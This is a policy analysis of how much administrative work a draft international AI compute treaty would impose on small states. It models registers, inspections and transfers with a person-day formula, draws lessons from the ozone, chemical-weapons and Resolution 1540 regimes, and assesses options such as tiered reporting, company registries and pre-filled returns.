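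None of the five treaties covers an asset that changes as quickly as AI chips, and their deadlines allow states to report very old data. Ozone data for January 2024 were not due until the end of September 2025, almost 21 months later, and chemical data for the same month were due after about 15 months. These delays do limited harm because last year's refrigerant imports are still worth knowing, but an AI chip figure that old could describe a cluster that the owner has since doubled or sold. None of the treaties requires a full inventory every 90 days, so their records cannot show how many small states would keep up with updates that frequent.

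The consequences of an error could also be more serious under an AI treaty. Uganda could cut its reported HFC figure by more than half without much embarrassment. Under Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty, an unreported training run could lead to sanctions or, in the extreme, an attack. Stronger penalties might bring in reports sooner, as the enforcement theory predicts, but they might also make a junior official who finds three forgotten servers afraid to report them.

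## How much work an AI treaty would create for a small administration

The workload depends first on how many AI chips a country has, and few governments know. Governments treat computing capacity as a strategic asset but do not systematically track it, according to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*. Researchers have pieced together estimates from cloud companies' websites, news reports and planning documents. The estimates agree on the broad picture but often differ on particular countries.

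### Where the chips are

Most AI computing capacity is in the United States. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, in *GPU Clusters*, a database of more than 500 sites, put about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance there in May 2025 and 15% in China. The database covers only 10–20% of world capacity, but they think the distribution is broadly representative. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, identified the AI sites among 9,946 data centres using public evidence and features such as liquid cooling. If companies carry out their announced plans, there will be 391 AI sites by 2030. The United States would have 73% of their capacity, and the ten largest national markets together 93%.

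These sites would average about 124 megawatts, enough to run nearly 90,000 H100s if each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. Countries outside the top ten would share about 3.4 gigawatts, enough for 27 average sites. If a treaty covered only sites of this size, fewer than 40 states would therefore have anything to declare, and probably far fewer.

Researchers at the University of Oxford included smaller sites by counting cloud regions, which are groups of linked data centres whose capacity companies such as Amazon rent out. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. Two other accounts of the research give slightly different totals: The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* gives 32 countries,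 and a Deloitte article gives 34. The number of countries may be growing, since six large cloud companies opened 15 regions in 2025, up from 8 in 2024, according to S&P Global (2026). The new locations included Mexico, Thailand and New Zealand, though a cloud region doesn't necessarily have AI chips.

Cloud counts leave out government supercomputers and the clusters that companies keep for their own use. They also show which types of chips are available to rent in a place but not how many, because providers do not publish their capacity, as the OECD explains in its notes on a similar dataset.

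Estimates of AI computing in South Korea differ widely. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment listed the country among American allies with no major publicly known concentrations of AI chips in operation. But Xie and colleagues found that South Korea, the United States and China together used about 80% of the electricity that AI data centres consumed in 2024. Carnegie considered only publicly known chips, while Xie's team also inferred AI use from a building's power supply and cooling. South Korea clearly has some chips. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects by the American think tank CNAS, reports that the phone company SK Telecom trained its A.X K1 model on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200s. Because researchers disagree this much about a rich and well-documented country, estimates for poorer ones deserve little confidence.

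At the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, universities and ordinary companies would also have to report. The University of Cape Town is building a shared cluster for African researchers with a grant of about $4.2 million. It has not disclosed the number of chips, but about $500,000, an eighth of the grant, would buy 16 H100s at 2025 prices. Some firms outside the AI industry own much larger machines. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* lists Telus, SoftBank, NTT and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras in the ranking of the world's 500 fastest computers. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the Philippine broadband provider Converge ICT has announced AI data-centre infrastructure with the server maker Supermicro.

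Nobody has counted the countries above the 16-chip limit. The number is probably over 100, but this is a guess based on the $500,000 price, which a large university, bank, telecoms company or security service in most countries could afford.

| What the treaty covers | States with something to declare | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sites of about 90,000 H100-equivalents | Fewer than 40 by 2030, probably far fewer | Capacity figures from Xie and colleagues |
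| Public cloud chips suitable for training | 24 | Oxford count |
| Any public cloud AI chips | 32 to 34 | Oxford count |
| Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Probably over 100 | Guess from the price |

### The yearly routine

A simple formula gives a rough estimate of the yearly work:

B = F + N × s + E × t + I × v

B is the number of person-days of treaty work a year. It is the sum of F days of fixed work that every state has, s days for each of N declared sites, t days for each of E transfer notices and v days for each of I inspections. Nobody has measured F, s, t or v for AI chips, so the values used here are assumptions: F = 60, s = 5, t = 0.5 and v = 10.

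The fixed 60 days consist of ten for each of the four quarterly registers and twenty for meetings, correspondence and training. The five days per site consist of one for each quarterly update and one for a visit. The formula counts sites rather than chips because an operator with 4,000 chips can export a list of serial numbers almost as easily as one with 40.

| State | Sites | Transfers | Inspections | Calculation | Days a year | Posts (220 working days) |
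|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clusters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0.3 |
| A few clusters | 3 | 6 | 1 | 60 + 15 + 3 + 10 | 88 | 0.4 |
| Many clusters | 40 | 100 | 12 | 60 + 200 + 50 + 120 | 430 | 2.0 |

Even a very small government could probably find 88 days a year, or 0.4 of a post. If all 193 UN members had only the fixed work, they would need about 53 full-time officials between them. However, the work is hard to organise because challenge inspections and other parties' queries can come at any time, so somebody has to be available all year. A government would need at least two trained people, both of whom would spend most of their time on other work.

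The next table changes F and s one at a time.

| State | Original estimate | F = 30 | F = 120 | s = 2 | s = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clusters | 60 | 30 | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| A few clusters | 88 | 58 | 148 | 79 | 118 |
| Many clusters | 430 | 400 | 490 | 310 | 830 |

Most of the work in a small state is fixed. Fixed work accounts for 68% of the total in the state with three sites but only 14% in the state with forty. Doubling F would therefore increase the small state's workload by a much larger percentage, while a shorter form for each site would help the larger state more. At the assumed values, site work exceeds fixed work once a country has more than 12 sites. If transfers and inspections grow in proportion to sites, as in the third example, a country needs one full-time official at about 17 sites.

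A trading hub that owns no clusters could still have a heavy workload, because the draft sets no minimum size for transfer notices. With 2,000 small shipments of AI chips a year, the formula gives 1,060 days of work, or nearly five posts.

### How realistic the values are

The best available check on F is the 2024 poll of officials who prepare biological weapons reports. About half of them spent two weeks or more on their country's annual report, which is consistent with ten days per register. Updating a register should take less time than preparing the first one, so the assumption may be too high. But neither the poll nor the formula includes the time that customs officers, universities and data-centre staff spend answering questions. For example, if each of the 50 or so institutions that worked on Mauritius's climate report had spent just five days on it, the total would have been about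 250 days.

Ozone funding suggests a larger commitment. The minimum grant for a national ozone office is $60,000 a year, enough for two officials where each costs $30,000. Ozone offices do more than report, so the grant is only a loose upper limit on the cost of reporting.

Half a day per transfer is probably too little. In 2023, 70% of chemical transfers produced discrepancies. If chip transfers did so at the same rate, and each discrepancy took two extra days to resolve, the average would rise from 0.5 to 1.9 days per transfer, and the total for the state with forty sites would rise from 430 to 570 days.

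The number of inspections is a political choice. In 2024 the OPCW inspected about 4% of declarable chemical facilities, while the examples here assume about one inspection a year for every three AI sites. At the OPCW's rate, the state with forty sites would have one or two inspections a year instead of twelve, and its total would fall to about 325 days. Even a state with no declared clusters would need 260 days, or more than one post, if it received the draft AI treaty's maximum of 20 challenge inspections.

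The formula also omits some duties in the draft treaty. Reporting ten training runs a year, at three days each, would add 30 days. Enforcing the ban on certain AI research and controlling exports of ordinary computer chips could add much more. The 60-day figure therefore suits a treaty limited to chip declarations better than the full draft.

### The first 120 days

Starting up would probably be harder than the routine work. The draft sets a 120-day deadline for the first register, or about 86 working days. A government can prepare before the treaty takes effect, but one with two part-time officials might not.

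The search alone could occupy more than one person. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) counts 64 data centres in South Africa, 28 in Nigeria, 19 in Kenya, 14 in Morocco and 13 in Egypt. Most of them may have no AI chips, but officials would still have to ask. The following example uses Kenya's 19 data centres, but its other figures are invented. If another 60 universities, ministries, telecoms companies and banks might own a cluster, contacting all 79 organisations at one day each and visiting 20 of them at three days each would take 139 days. Drafting the law (60 days) and setting up the forms and database (30 days) would bring the total to 229. The government would then need nearly three people working full time from the first day, compared with 0.4 of a post in a normal year.

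Xie and colleagues' research suggests how inconclusive the search could be. Of 451 possible AI facilities they examined closely, only 181 had public evidence good enough to confirm AI use. The team treated data centres without such evidence as unresolved, because a lack of public information does not show that a site has no AI chips. Officials can do better if they have the power to enter a building and count the chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras immediately, while more advanced methods still need research.

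Passing the law may be a bigger obstacle than the search, because extra staff can speed up the search but can't make a parliament legislate faster. The United States took about 18 months to pass its law on chemical weapons declarations, more than four times as long as the draft allows for the first register. A government without a law might still submit a register on time, but it would probably be incomplete.

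If a university must move its cluster to a monitored data centre, somebody also has to find space, agree a price and decide who is liable for damage. The register cannot be accurate until this work is finished, even though none of it is reporting.

### Skills, secrecy and foreign owners

Person-days are also a poor measure of the work if the available official lacks the right skills. A.X K1, SK Telecom's model, is a good example. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

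training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. A.X K1 has 519 billion but uses only 33 billion of them for any one token, and it trained on about 10 trillion tokens. The last two figures give an estimate of about 2 × 10^24 operations for its training, twice the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban new training. An official who used 519 billion instead of 33 billion would get an estimate 16 times too high.

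The number of chips provides a second check. At full speed in a common number format, about 1,300 H200s could perform roughly 8 × 10^24 operations in the 73 days of the main training. The company's chips would have run at about a quarter of that speed. An official has to judge whether this is normal or a sign that the chips were also doing other work. Few people can judge this, and AI companies would pay them more than most ministries can.

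Officials would also have to protect sensitive information. A register of every chip's location and serial number would help thieves and might reveal military sites. Training reports could be even more sensitive, since they would give officials access to a company's code and data. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without proper limits could expose sensitive information, and much of the technology they recommend to protect it still needs development. Meanwhile, a small office would need vetted staff, secure computers and a record of who had opened each file. If these security measures took 20 days a year, they would increase the workload by a third in a state with no clusters but by less than 5% in the state with forty.

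Much of the information will belong to private companies, which owned 80% of the computing capacity in Pilz and colleagues' database in 2025, up from 40% in 2019. Many of these companies are foreign. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18% of them, but those projects accounted for 48% of the investment. Among AI projects, the shares were 27% and 56%. The paper could not identify the operator's nationality for about half of the projects, and a government with the same gap in its records might not know whom to ask for the information.

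A state normally has legal authority over buildings on its territory. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, describes a model of AI governance in which states use that authority over the chips they host. But the local manager of a foreign data centre may have no access to customer records, and the parent company may say that its own country's law forbids disclosure. If the host government threatens to withdraw the operating licence, the company can threaten to invest elsewhere. The operator may not be the user either, since many AI supercomputers are available remotely (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025). A host government could therefore know how many chips a site has without knowing who is training a model on them.

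Foreign ownership can also make reporting easier. A large cloud company could use the same inventory software and legal team in twenty countries, whereas a local university might have to set up its own reporting process. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* argues that the United States could regulate foreign data centres through the American companies that operate them. If it ordered those companies to share their records with host governments, some small states would get better data than they could collect themselves, but they would depend on American cooperation to complete their declarations.

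### Why the thresholds may have to fall

Compute thresholds are a substitute for measuring what a model can do, and they become outdated as developers learn to train better models with less computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

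Anthropic had supported a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point for regulation in California. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish now warns that this threshold alone would miss some strong models, and the company has proposed 10^25 since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Models are also improving faster. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the error of OpenAI's models in predicting text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Only better methods would make it necessary to lower a compute threshold, and the error figures alone do not show how much of the improvement came from better methods rather than more computing power.

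The draft treaty's ban starts at 10^24 operations, one hundredth of the level Anthropic described, but efficiency gains would weaken it too. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two near-frontier models of 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations respectively. If training became six times more efficient, a developer could match either model without crossing the limit.

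In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worried that Anthropic's disclosure undermines compute treaties, because unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to train dangerous models, or might be already. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic was describing most of its models, so the strongest may have used more computing power. He also argued that the effect on a treaty depends on how much computing power the most dangerous abilities require. To keep a treaty effective for longer, Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes training more efficient. If the ban worked, the thresholds would not have to fall as quickly.

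Lowering the training threshold would be a reason to lower the chip threshold too. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s take about two years to reach 10^24 operations. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 made training about three times as efficient. If the treaty lowered its training threshold by the same factor, 16 chips could reach it in eight months. To restore the two-year margin, the limit on undeclared clusters would have to fall to about five chips. A tenfold efficiency gain would reduce it to fewer than two. Under either limit, an organisation would have to declare a single standard eight-chip server, which would cost about $250,000 at the same price per chip.

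If only states with covered chips must report, lowering the treaty's threshold could raise the number of reporting states from fewer than 40, when it covers only very large sites, to over 100 at 16 chips and nearly every state at five. Scher and colleagues' draft instead requires every party to file a register, so the main effect of a lower threshold would be that more parties declare chips rather than file empty registers.

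A lower threshold would also give more states training runs to report. A threshold of 10^26 operations would cover a few large developers, but one of 10^24 would also cover a model like A.X K1, which belongs to a phone company. By June 2026, CNAS had counted 21 government-backed projects to train below-frontier models from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024.

If the limit were lowered, a state with three clusters above the old one might have 15 sites and 15 transfers a year to report. With one inspection, its workload would rise from 88 days to about 153, or 0.7 of a post. Officials would also have to repeat much of the original search, because they had asked only who had more than 16 chips and would not know who had five. In the earlier example, that search took 139 days, more than the state's routine workload before the change.

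## Ways to lighten the duty or help states meet it

Most of a small state's work under the draft AI treaty is the same however many data centres it has, so a shorter form for each one would hardly help. Other options are to require fewer reports from states with few chips, pay for officials, collect data from companies, prepare reports on a government's behalf, or automate some of the work.

### Fewer reports from states with few chips

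Under a tiered treaty, a state with no covered clusters would confirm that it had none once a year on a short form. A state with a few would send one inventory a year, and only states above a set limit would update a register every 90 days. Full duties would start when someone ordered chips that would take the state over the limit, much as a state loses the revised nuclear exemption when it decides to build a reactor.

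Several proposals already vary the duties by the size of a site or training run rather than by state. Scher and colleagues consider requiring states to declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 within another 30 days. Their draft also allows lighter inspection of sensitive clusters, though they warn that states might see this as unfair. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to uses of thousands of chips so that it does not intrude on smaller uses.

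Filing one return a year would halve the work for a state with no clusters, from 60 days a year to 30. In the earlier estimate, that state spends 40 days a year on four registers and 20 on meetings, correspondence and training. The state with three clusters would go from 88 days to 49, partly because each site would need one update instead of four.

Critics can reply that owners will move their chips to wherever the rules are lightest. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives an example of a state avoiding a rule in arms control. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then planned missiles that would enter an orbital path but come down before completing a circuit, which the treaty did not forbid. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on a better definition until 1979.

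A limit on chips could leave a similar gap. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s would reach the draft's ban threshold of 10^24 operations in under 12 days, and 100 would reach it in about four months. A yearly inventory could miss a banned training run in either case. If a hundred states each had 100 lightly reported chips, and developers could link all 10,000 without losing efficiency, they would reach the threshold in little more than a day.

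The best way to lighten the duty is to reduce the paperwork and keep the other controls. Every state would still have to give notice of chip transfers and accept monitoring of its clusters. Chips could then reach a state with lighter reporting duties only with the treaty body's approval or through smuggling, and smuggled chips would probably be missing from a quarterly register anyway. The treaty body would also have to track the total number of chips across all such states.

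### A permanent office

As a form of capacity-building, the treaty could pay for two trained officials in each state that needed them and supply a model law, forms and a database. In the earlier example based on Kenya's data centres, the first register took 229 days of preparation. Suppose the model law cut drafting from 60 days to 20, and the ready-made forms and database cut another 30 days of work to 5. The total would fall to 164 days, which two people could finish within the 120-day deadline. The search for chips would still take 139 of those days.

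Getting ministries to agree can take longer than any of this. Costa Rica is preparing a plan to carry out Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors such as terrorists. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, reports that the country held its first workshop in August 2025 and its second in April 2026. At the second, which Germany paid for, more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and other institutions were still turning priorities into specific measures.

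National reporting offices would cost little to fund. At the ozone treaty's minimum of $60,000 a year per country, offices in 140 countries would cost $8.4 million a year, about the price of 270 H100 chips in 2025. Sustaining that funding would be harder. In March 2026, UN bodies met to discuss sharing the costs of their work on Security Council Resolution 1540, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs described an "increasingly constrained and competitive funding environment". An AI treaty could avoid this problem by paying for the offices from compulsory dues.

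Dependence on consultants is a more serious problem. An AI treaty could reduce it by paying officials' salaries every year, as the ozone grants do, and using consultants only for unusual tasks, such as the first search. It could also require each office to keep written records of its sources and methods. These records would help new officials take over, though they would not stop AI companies from hiring the trained ones.

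### Reports from companies

Because chip makers know what they have sold, a treaty could require companies to report to a central registry instead of relying on small governments, which may not know what chips their own universities have bought. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that reports from six companies would be enough to start the registry: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Sellers and resellers would report each transfer of an advanced chip, and later each chip would have a unique identity number.

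*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a fuller system. Manufacturers would register every chip in a database that records its owners, movements and declared use. The database could exchange data with customs agencies, cloud companies and chip sellers. Customs officers would check shipments against it and seize undeclared chips, and certified auditors would visit large data centres. This system would give customs services in low-capacity states more work while reducing the work of other officials.

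Records from six companies would not be enough to find a cluster in a university basement. Many buyers get complete servers from companies such as Dell, Supermicro or Lenovo, so Nvidia's records might show a sale to the server maker but not to the university. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues propose also collecting sales records from server makers and from other chip makers such as AMD and Huawei. Belfield's six companies make more sense for his purpose of tracking the large concentrations of chips needed for the most advanced models.

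Cloud companies could supply information that no chip register contains. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud company checks that it has done so before providing the computing power. A government could then learn that a local start-up was training a model on chips rented abroad. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a paper listed by the Institute for Law & AI, finds strong benefits from international oversight of compute providers but lower or mixed benefits from oversight of chip distribution.

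Company reports would help most with the first search and with frequent shipments. If sales records cut the number of organisations to contact in the Kenyan example from 79 to 15, and officials visited all 15, the search would take 60 days instead of 139. If officials only had to confirm the seller's notice of each transfer, which would take a tenth of a day, the trading hub with 2,000 shipments a year would need 260 days of work instead of 1,060. The state with three clusters would save only about two days a year.

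Resale and smuggling would make the registry less accurate. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that smuggled chips may have no formal records, which would hide them from anyone tracing supply chains or payments. Belfield would hold the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip, which would give every seller a reason to check its customers. He also thinks random audits would probably catch diversion, because frontier training takes so many chips. That argument is persuasive for a missing shipment of 10,000 chips, but not for 17 missing chips, which would be enough to form a covered cluster under the draft treaty.

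Producers outside the treaty would leave a larger gap. If China did not join, its chip makers would have no duty to report, and customers anywhere could buy from them without appearing in the registry. Scher and colleagues propose halting production wherever monitoring is not feasible, but a treaty cannot bind a non-member. The registry therefore depends on the leading powers joining, as the draft treaty does.

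A government may also resent foreign companies telling an international body who owns computers on its territory. The registry could send each entry to the host government first and give it, say, 30 days to add or correct information. The government would still make the official declaration, but it could not keep the seller's report from the treaty body.

### Returns that someone else prepares

The treaty body could use data from companies to fill in most of a state's return, then ask the government to check it. The committee that oversees Resolution 1540 already does something similar. According to the committee's *1540 Matrices*, its experts prepare a standard table for every UN member, mainly from the country's own reports but also from other official information, including what the government has told other international bodies. The state can comment and add information, and the committee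 publishes the table only with the state's consent.

The experts mark a field with an X if they find evidence of a relevant measure, and with a question mark if the evidence is incomplete or may not be relevant. A blank means they have too little information. An X does not mean the state has fully met its obligation, and the committee does not use the tables to measure compliance. These marks would suit a chip return because an official could see which questions still needed work.

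By late 2025, 185 of the 193 UN members had sent the 1540 Committee at least one report (1540 Committee, 2025). That share is high, but the standard is easy to meet, since one report in more than twenty years is enough to count and the committee's *Guidelines for Reporting* set no template. The tables can't explain the high share either, because the experts compile them mainly from reports that states have already sent. But the tables show that a small international staff can keep a file on every country, including those that rarely report.

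For an AI treaty, the staff could combine company records, exporters' declarations and the state's previous return. If checking the result took four days instead of ten, the work would fall from 60 days to 36 in a state with no clusters and from 88 to 64 in the state with three.

A busy official may sign the form without reading it. The return would then only repeat what the treaty body already knew, and the government's signature would make it look better supported than it was. To reduce this risk, the form could leave some questions for the government to answer, such as which organisations it had asked and whether anyone had resold chips within the country. Occasional audits would show whether officials had really checked.

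Pre-filled returns also depend on a well-staffed secretariat. In March 2026 many Security Council members called for vacancies among the 1540 experts to be filled. A similar shortage under an AI treaty could delay the returns of a hundred countries at once.

Neighbouring states could also share an office. Ten states with no clusters would together need 600 working days a year, spread across twenty part-time officials if each state trained two. If one office handled meetings, correspondence and training for all ten, the total would fall to 420 days, or about two full-time posts. Full-time specialists would also be more likely to notice mistakes. Resolution 1540 has regional coordinators for Africa, Asia and the Pacific, the Americas, and the area of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. They advise governments and organise help, so they are only a partial precedent for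 an office that would file returns.

A shared office could demand records or enter a building only where national law allowed it, and such laws are uneven even among close partners. UNODA reports that only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have export control laws. Neighbours may also distrust each other too much to reveal where their chips are. It would be more realistic for the regional office to prepare returns and train staff, while an official in each country kept the legal powers and confidential details and was available for challenge inspections.

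### Chips and software that do the reporting

Some researchers want AI chips to report their own location. A trusted server would send a chip a coded question, and the chip would reply using a secret key stored inside it. Signals have a maximum speed, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × response time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. This could show that a chip was not on another continent, but in a region of small countries it might not show which country the chip was in. Using several nearby servers would narrow the area.

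If having chips do some of the reporting halved the routine work at each site and made most visits unnecessary, the time per site might fall from five days a year to two. A state with forty sites would save 120 days a year, and a state with three would save nine. A state with no clusters would save nothing, because it would have no such chips.

Security is the main obstacle. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracted a chip's key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms able to resist skilled state attackers would take two to five years to develop, while less secure versions could be ready within months. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found wider disagreement about hardware that could verify how rival states use their chips. Optimists expected it to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists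 thought it impossible. Baker and colleagues add that owners might have to replace insecure chips, which a university with one old cluster could struggle to afford.

The same hardware could let outsiders switch off a country's chips. Scher and colleagues list remote deactivation by the Executive Council as one method their treaty might use. A small state that ran public services on its only cluster would have good reason to worry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action, but this would protect a small state only if one of those parties was likely to take its side.

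AI models could help even a state with no chips by reading customs records, comparing them with last year's return and drafting the new one. They could also explain the rules to a new official in the local language. But a small office may not be able to catch their errors. For example, a model that overlooked the draft treaty's separate memory limit could conclude that ten H200 chips were too few to declare, and an official who didn't know about the limit would probably sign the return.

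Ordinary software with fixed rules could apply the thresholds more reliably than an AI model, leaving the model to read documents and draft text. A specialist in a regional office could check a sample of the returns. Confidentiality is a harder problem, because a government that uses a foreign company's AI service might have to tell that company where its military chips are. The government could run an open model on its own machines, but Barnett notes that the leading open models take up about a terabyte. That is most of the 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory a site can have before it counts as a covered cluster, so a ministry would probably have to use a smaller model or declare its own computers.

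### What states without AI industries want

These measures would help only if low-capacity states joined the treaty. No government seems to have said what it would want in return for filing a chip register, so the best evidence of what these states want comes from recent UN meetings on AI in general.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Uruguay spoke there for the Group of 77 (2026), a coalition of developing countries, and for China. It asked for permanent capacity-building to strengthen regulators and public administrations, rather than isolated training courses. It also asked for financing, technology transfer, fair access to data and digital infrastructure, and freedom for countries to set their own policies. In another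 statement, the Group of 77 argued that discussions of oversight are meaningful only if they come with concrete help, including technology on favourable terms.

Salaries for two officials would therefore meet only a small part of these demands. A government that expects AI to improve its hospitals and farms will probably care more about computing power than about help with reporting. The draft treaty presumes that members may buy AI chips, but it doesn't give them money to do so. The gradual route that Scher and colleagues outline comes closer to what such a government wants, because it includes pooled resources that would let countries benefit from AI without building everything themselves.

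Using shared computing abroad would also keep a country's reporting duties light, since it would have few chips of its own, but it could leave the country dependent on others. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warns that developing countries risk deepening their dependence on outside AI systems, including some trained on their own national data. These countries may prefer domestic chips, even if they have more to report.

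Developing countries also want a say in the rules. South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, said that a handful of large economies could not decide alone how AI is governed. In September the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive norms they had too little part in creating, according to a Reuters report published by Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). The Bangladeshi foreign minister said that 128 delegations had raised AI at the UN that year, up from five delegations four years earlier.

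The draft treaty conflicts with these demands because it gives most of the power to a council of the United States and China. It also fits poorly with China's public position. At the Geneva meeting, China's ambassador said the UN should remain the main channel for AI governance and defended countries' digital sovereignty, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

Small states might accept such a treaty anyway. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 without a vote of the wider UN membership, yet nearly every state has sent at least one report under it. Access to chips would be a stronger incentive than any that resolution offers. But sending one report is much less work than filing a register every 90 days, and a government that joined under pressure might file on time without looking very hard for chips.

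Small states would also have some bargaining power if they acted together. Barnett thinks the leading powers could probably manage a few uncooperative states through diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force, but enough untracked hardware in such states could make tracking impossible. The leading powers could gain cooperation with a fairly small concession, such as giving other members a vote on reporting rules and on how to spend the assistance budget. They would be less likely to give up control of the compute thresholds, which they would regard as a matter of national security.

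### A combined design

Tiering, company reports and pre-filled returns work well together. Chip makers, server makers and cloud companies would report to a central registry, and the treaty body would use this data to prepare each state's return. States with no more than 100 H100-equivalents in total would check their returns once a year, and other states would check them every quarter. All members would still give notice of transfers and accept monitoring of covered clusters.

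The table applies the assumptions above to the three example states. The state with three clusters stays under the limit if each has about 24 chips.

| Measure | No clusters (days a year) | Three clusters | Forty clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 60 | 88 | 430 |
| Yearly returns below the limit | 30 | 49 | 430 |
| Permanent office | 60 | 88 | 430 |
| Company reports of transfers | 60 | 86 | 390 |
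| Pre-filled returns | 36 | 64 | 406 |
| Chips that report their location | 60 | 79 | 310 |
| Yearly returns, company reports and pre-filled returns together | 24 | 41 | 366 |

The combined design would cut the work by more than half in both small states but by only 15% in the state with forty clusters, which would be more likely to have enough staff. These figures are reliable only if the assumptions behind them are, but the largest savings for small states come from sending fewer returns, which needs no new technology.

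Two officials would still have to be available all year, so compulsory dues would pay for a permanent office in any state that needed one. If an order would take a country over the limit at which full duties apply, the seller would hold the shipment until the government was ready to meet them. A team from the regional office could help it prepare. States could also correct honest mistakes without penalty if they gave inspectors access. Chips that report their location could later replace some inspection visits if they proved secure.

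This design would fail if a major chip producer stayed outside the treaty, because the pre-filled returns would then omit its sales in every country. Chips sold before the registry began would cause a similar problem at first, and Barnett considers them much harder to track than new production. Most AI chips are useful for only a few years, so this gap should shrink unless owners keep old chips running longer.

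More efficient training would be harder to cope with. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the treaty lowered its training threshold tenfold to keep up, 100 chips could reach it in under 12 days, so the limit for yearly returns would have to fall too. Barnett expects controls based on computing power would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were eventually enough to train a dangerous model.

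The lighter tier could fail even sooner if a developer trained a model that was dangerous to run. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. Inspectors would then have to monitor how people used very small clusters, including those too small for the current draft to cover. Yearly returns would no longer be enough for states with one university server, which would need close supervision.
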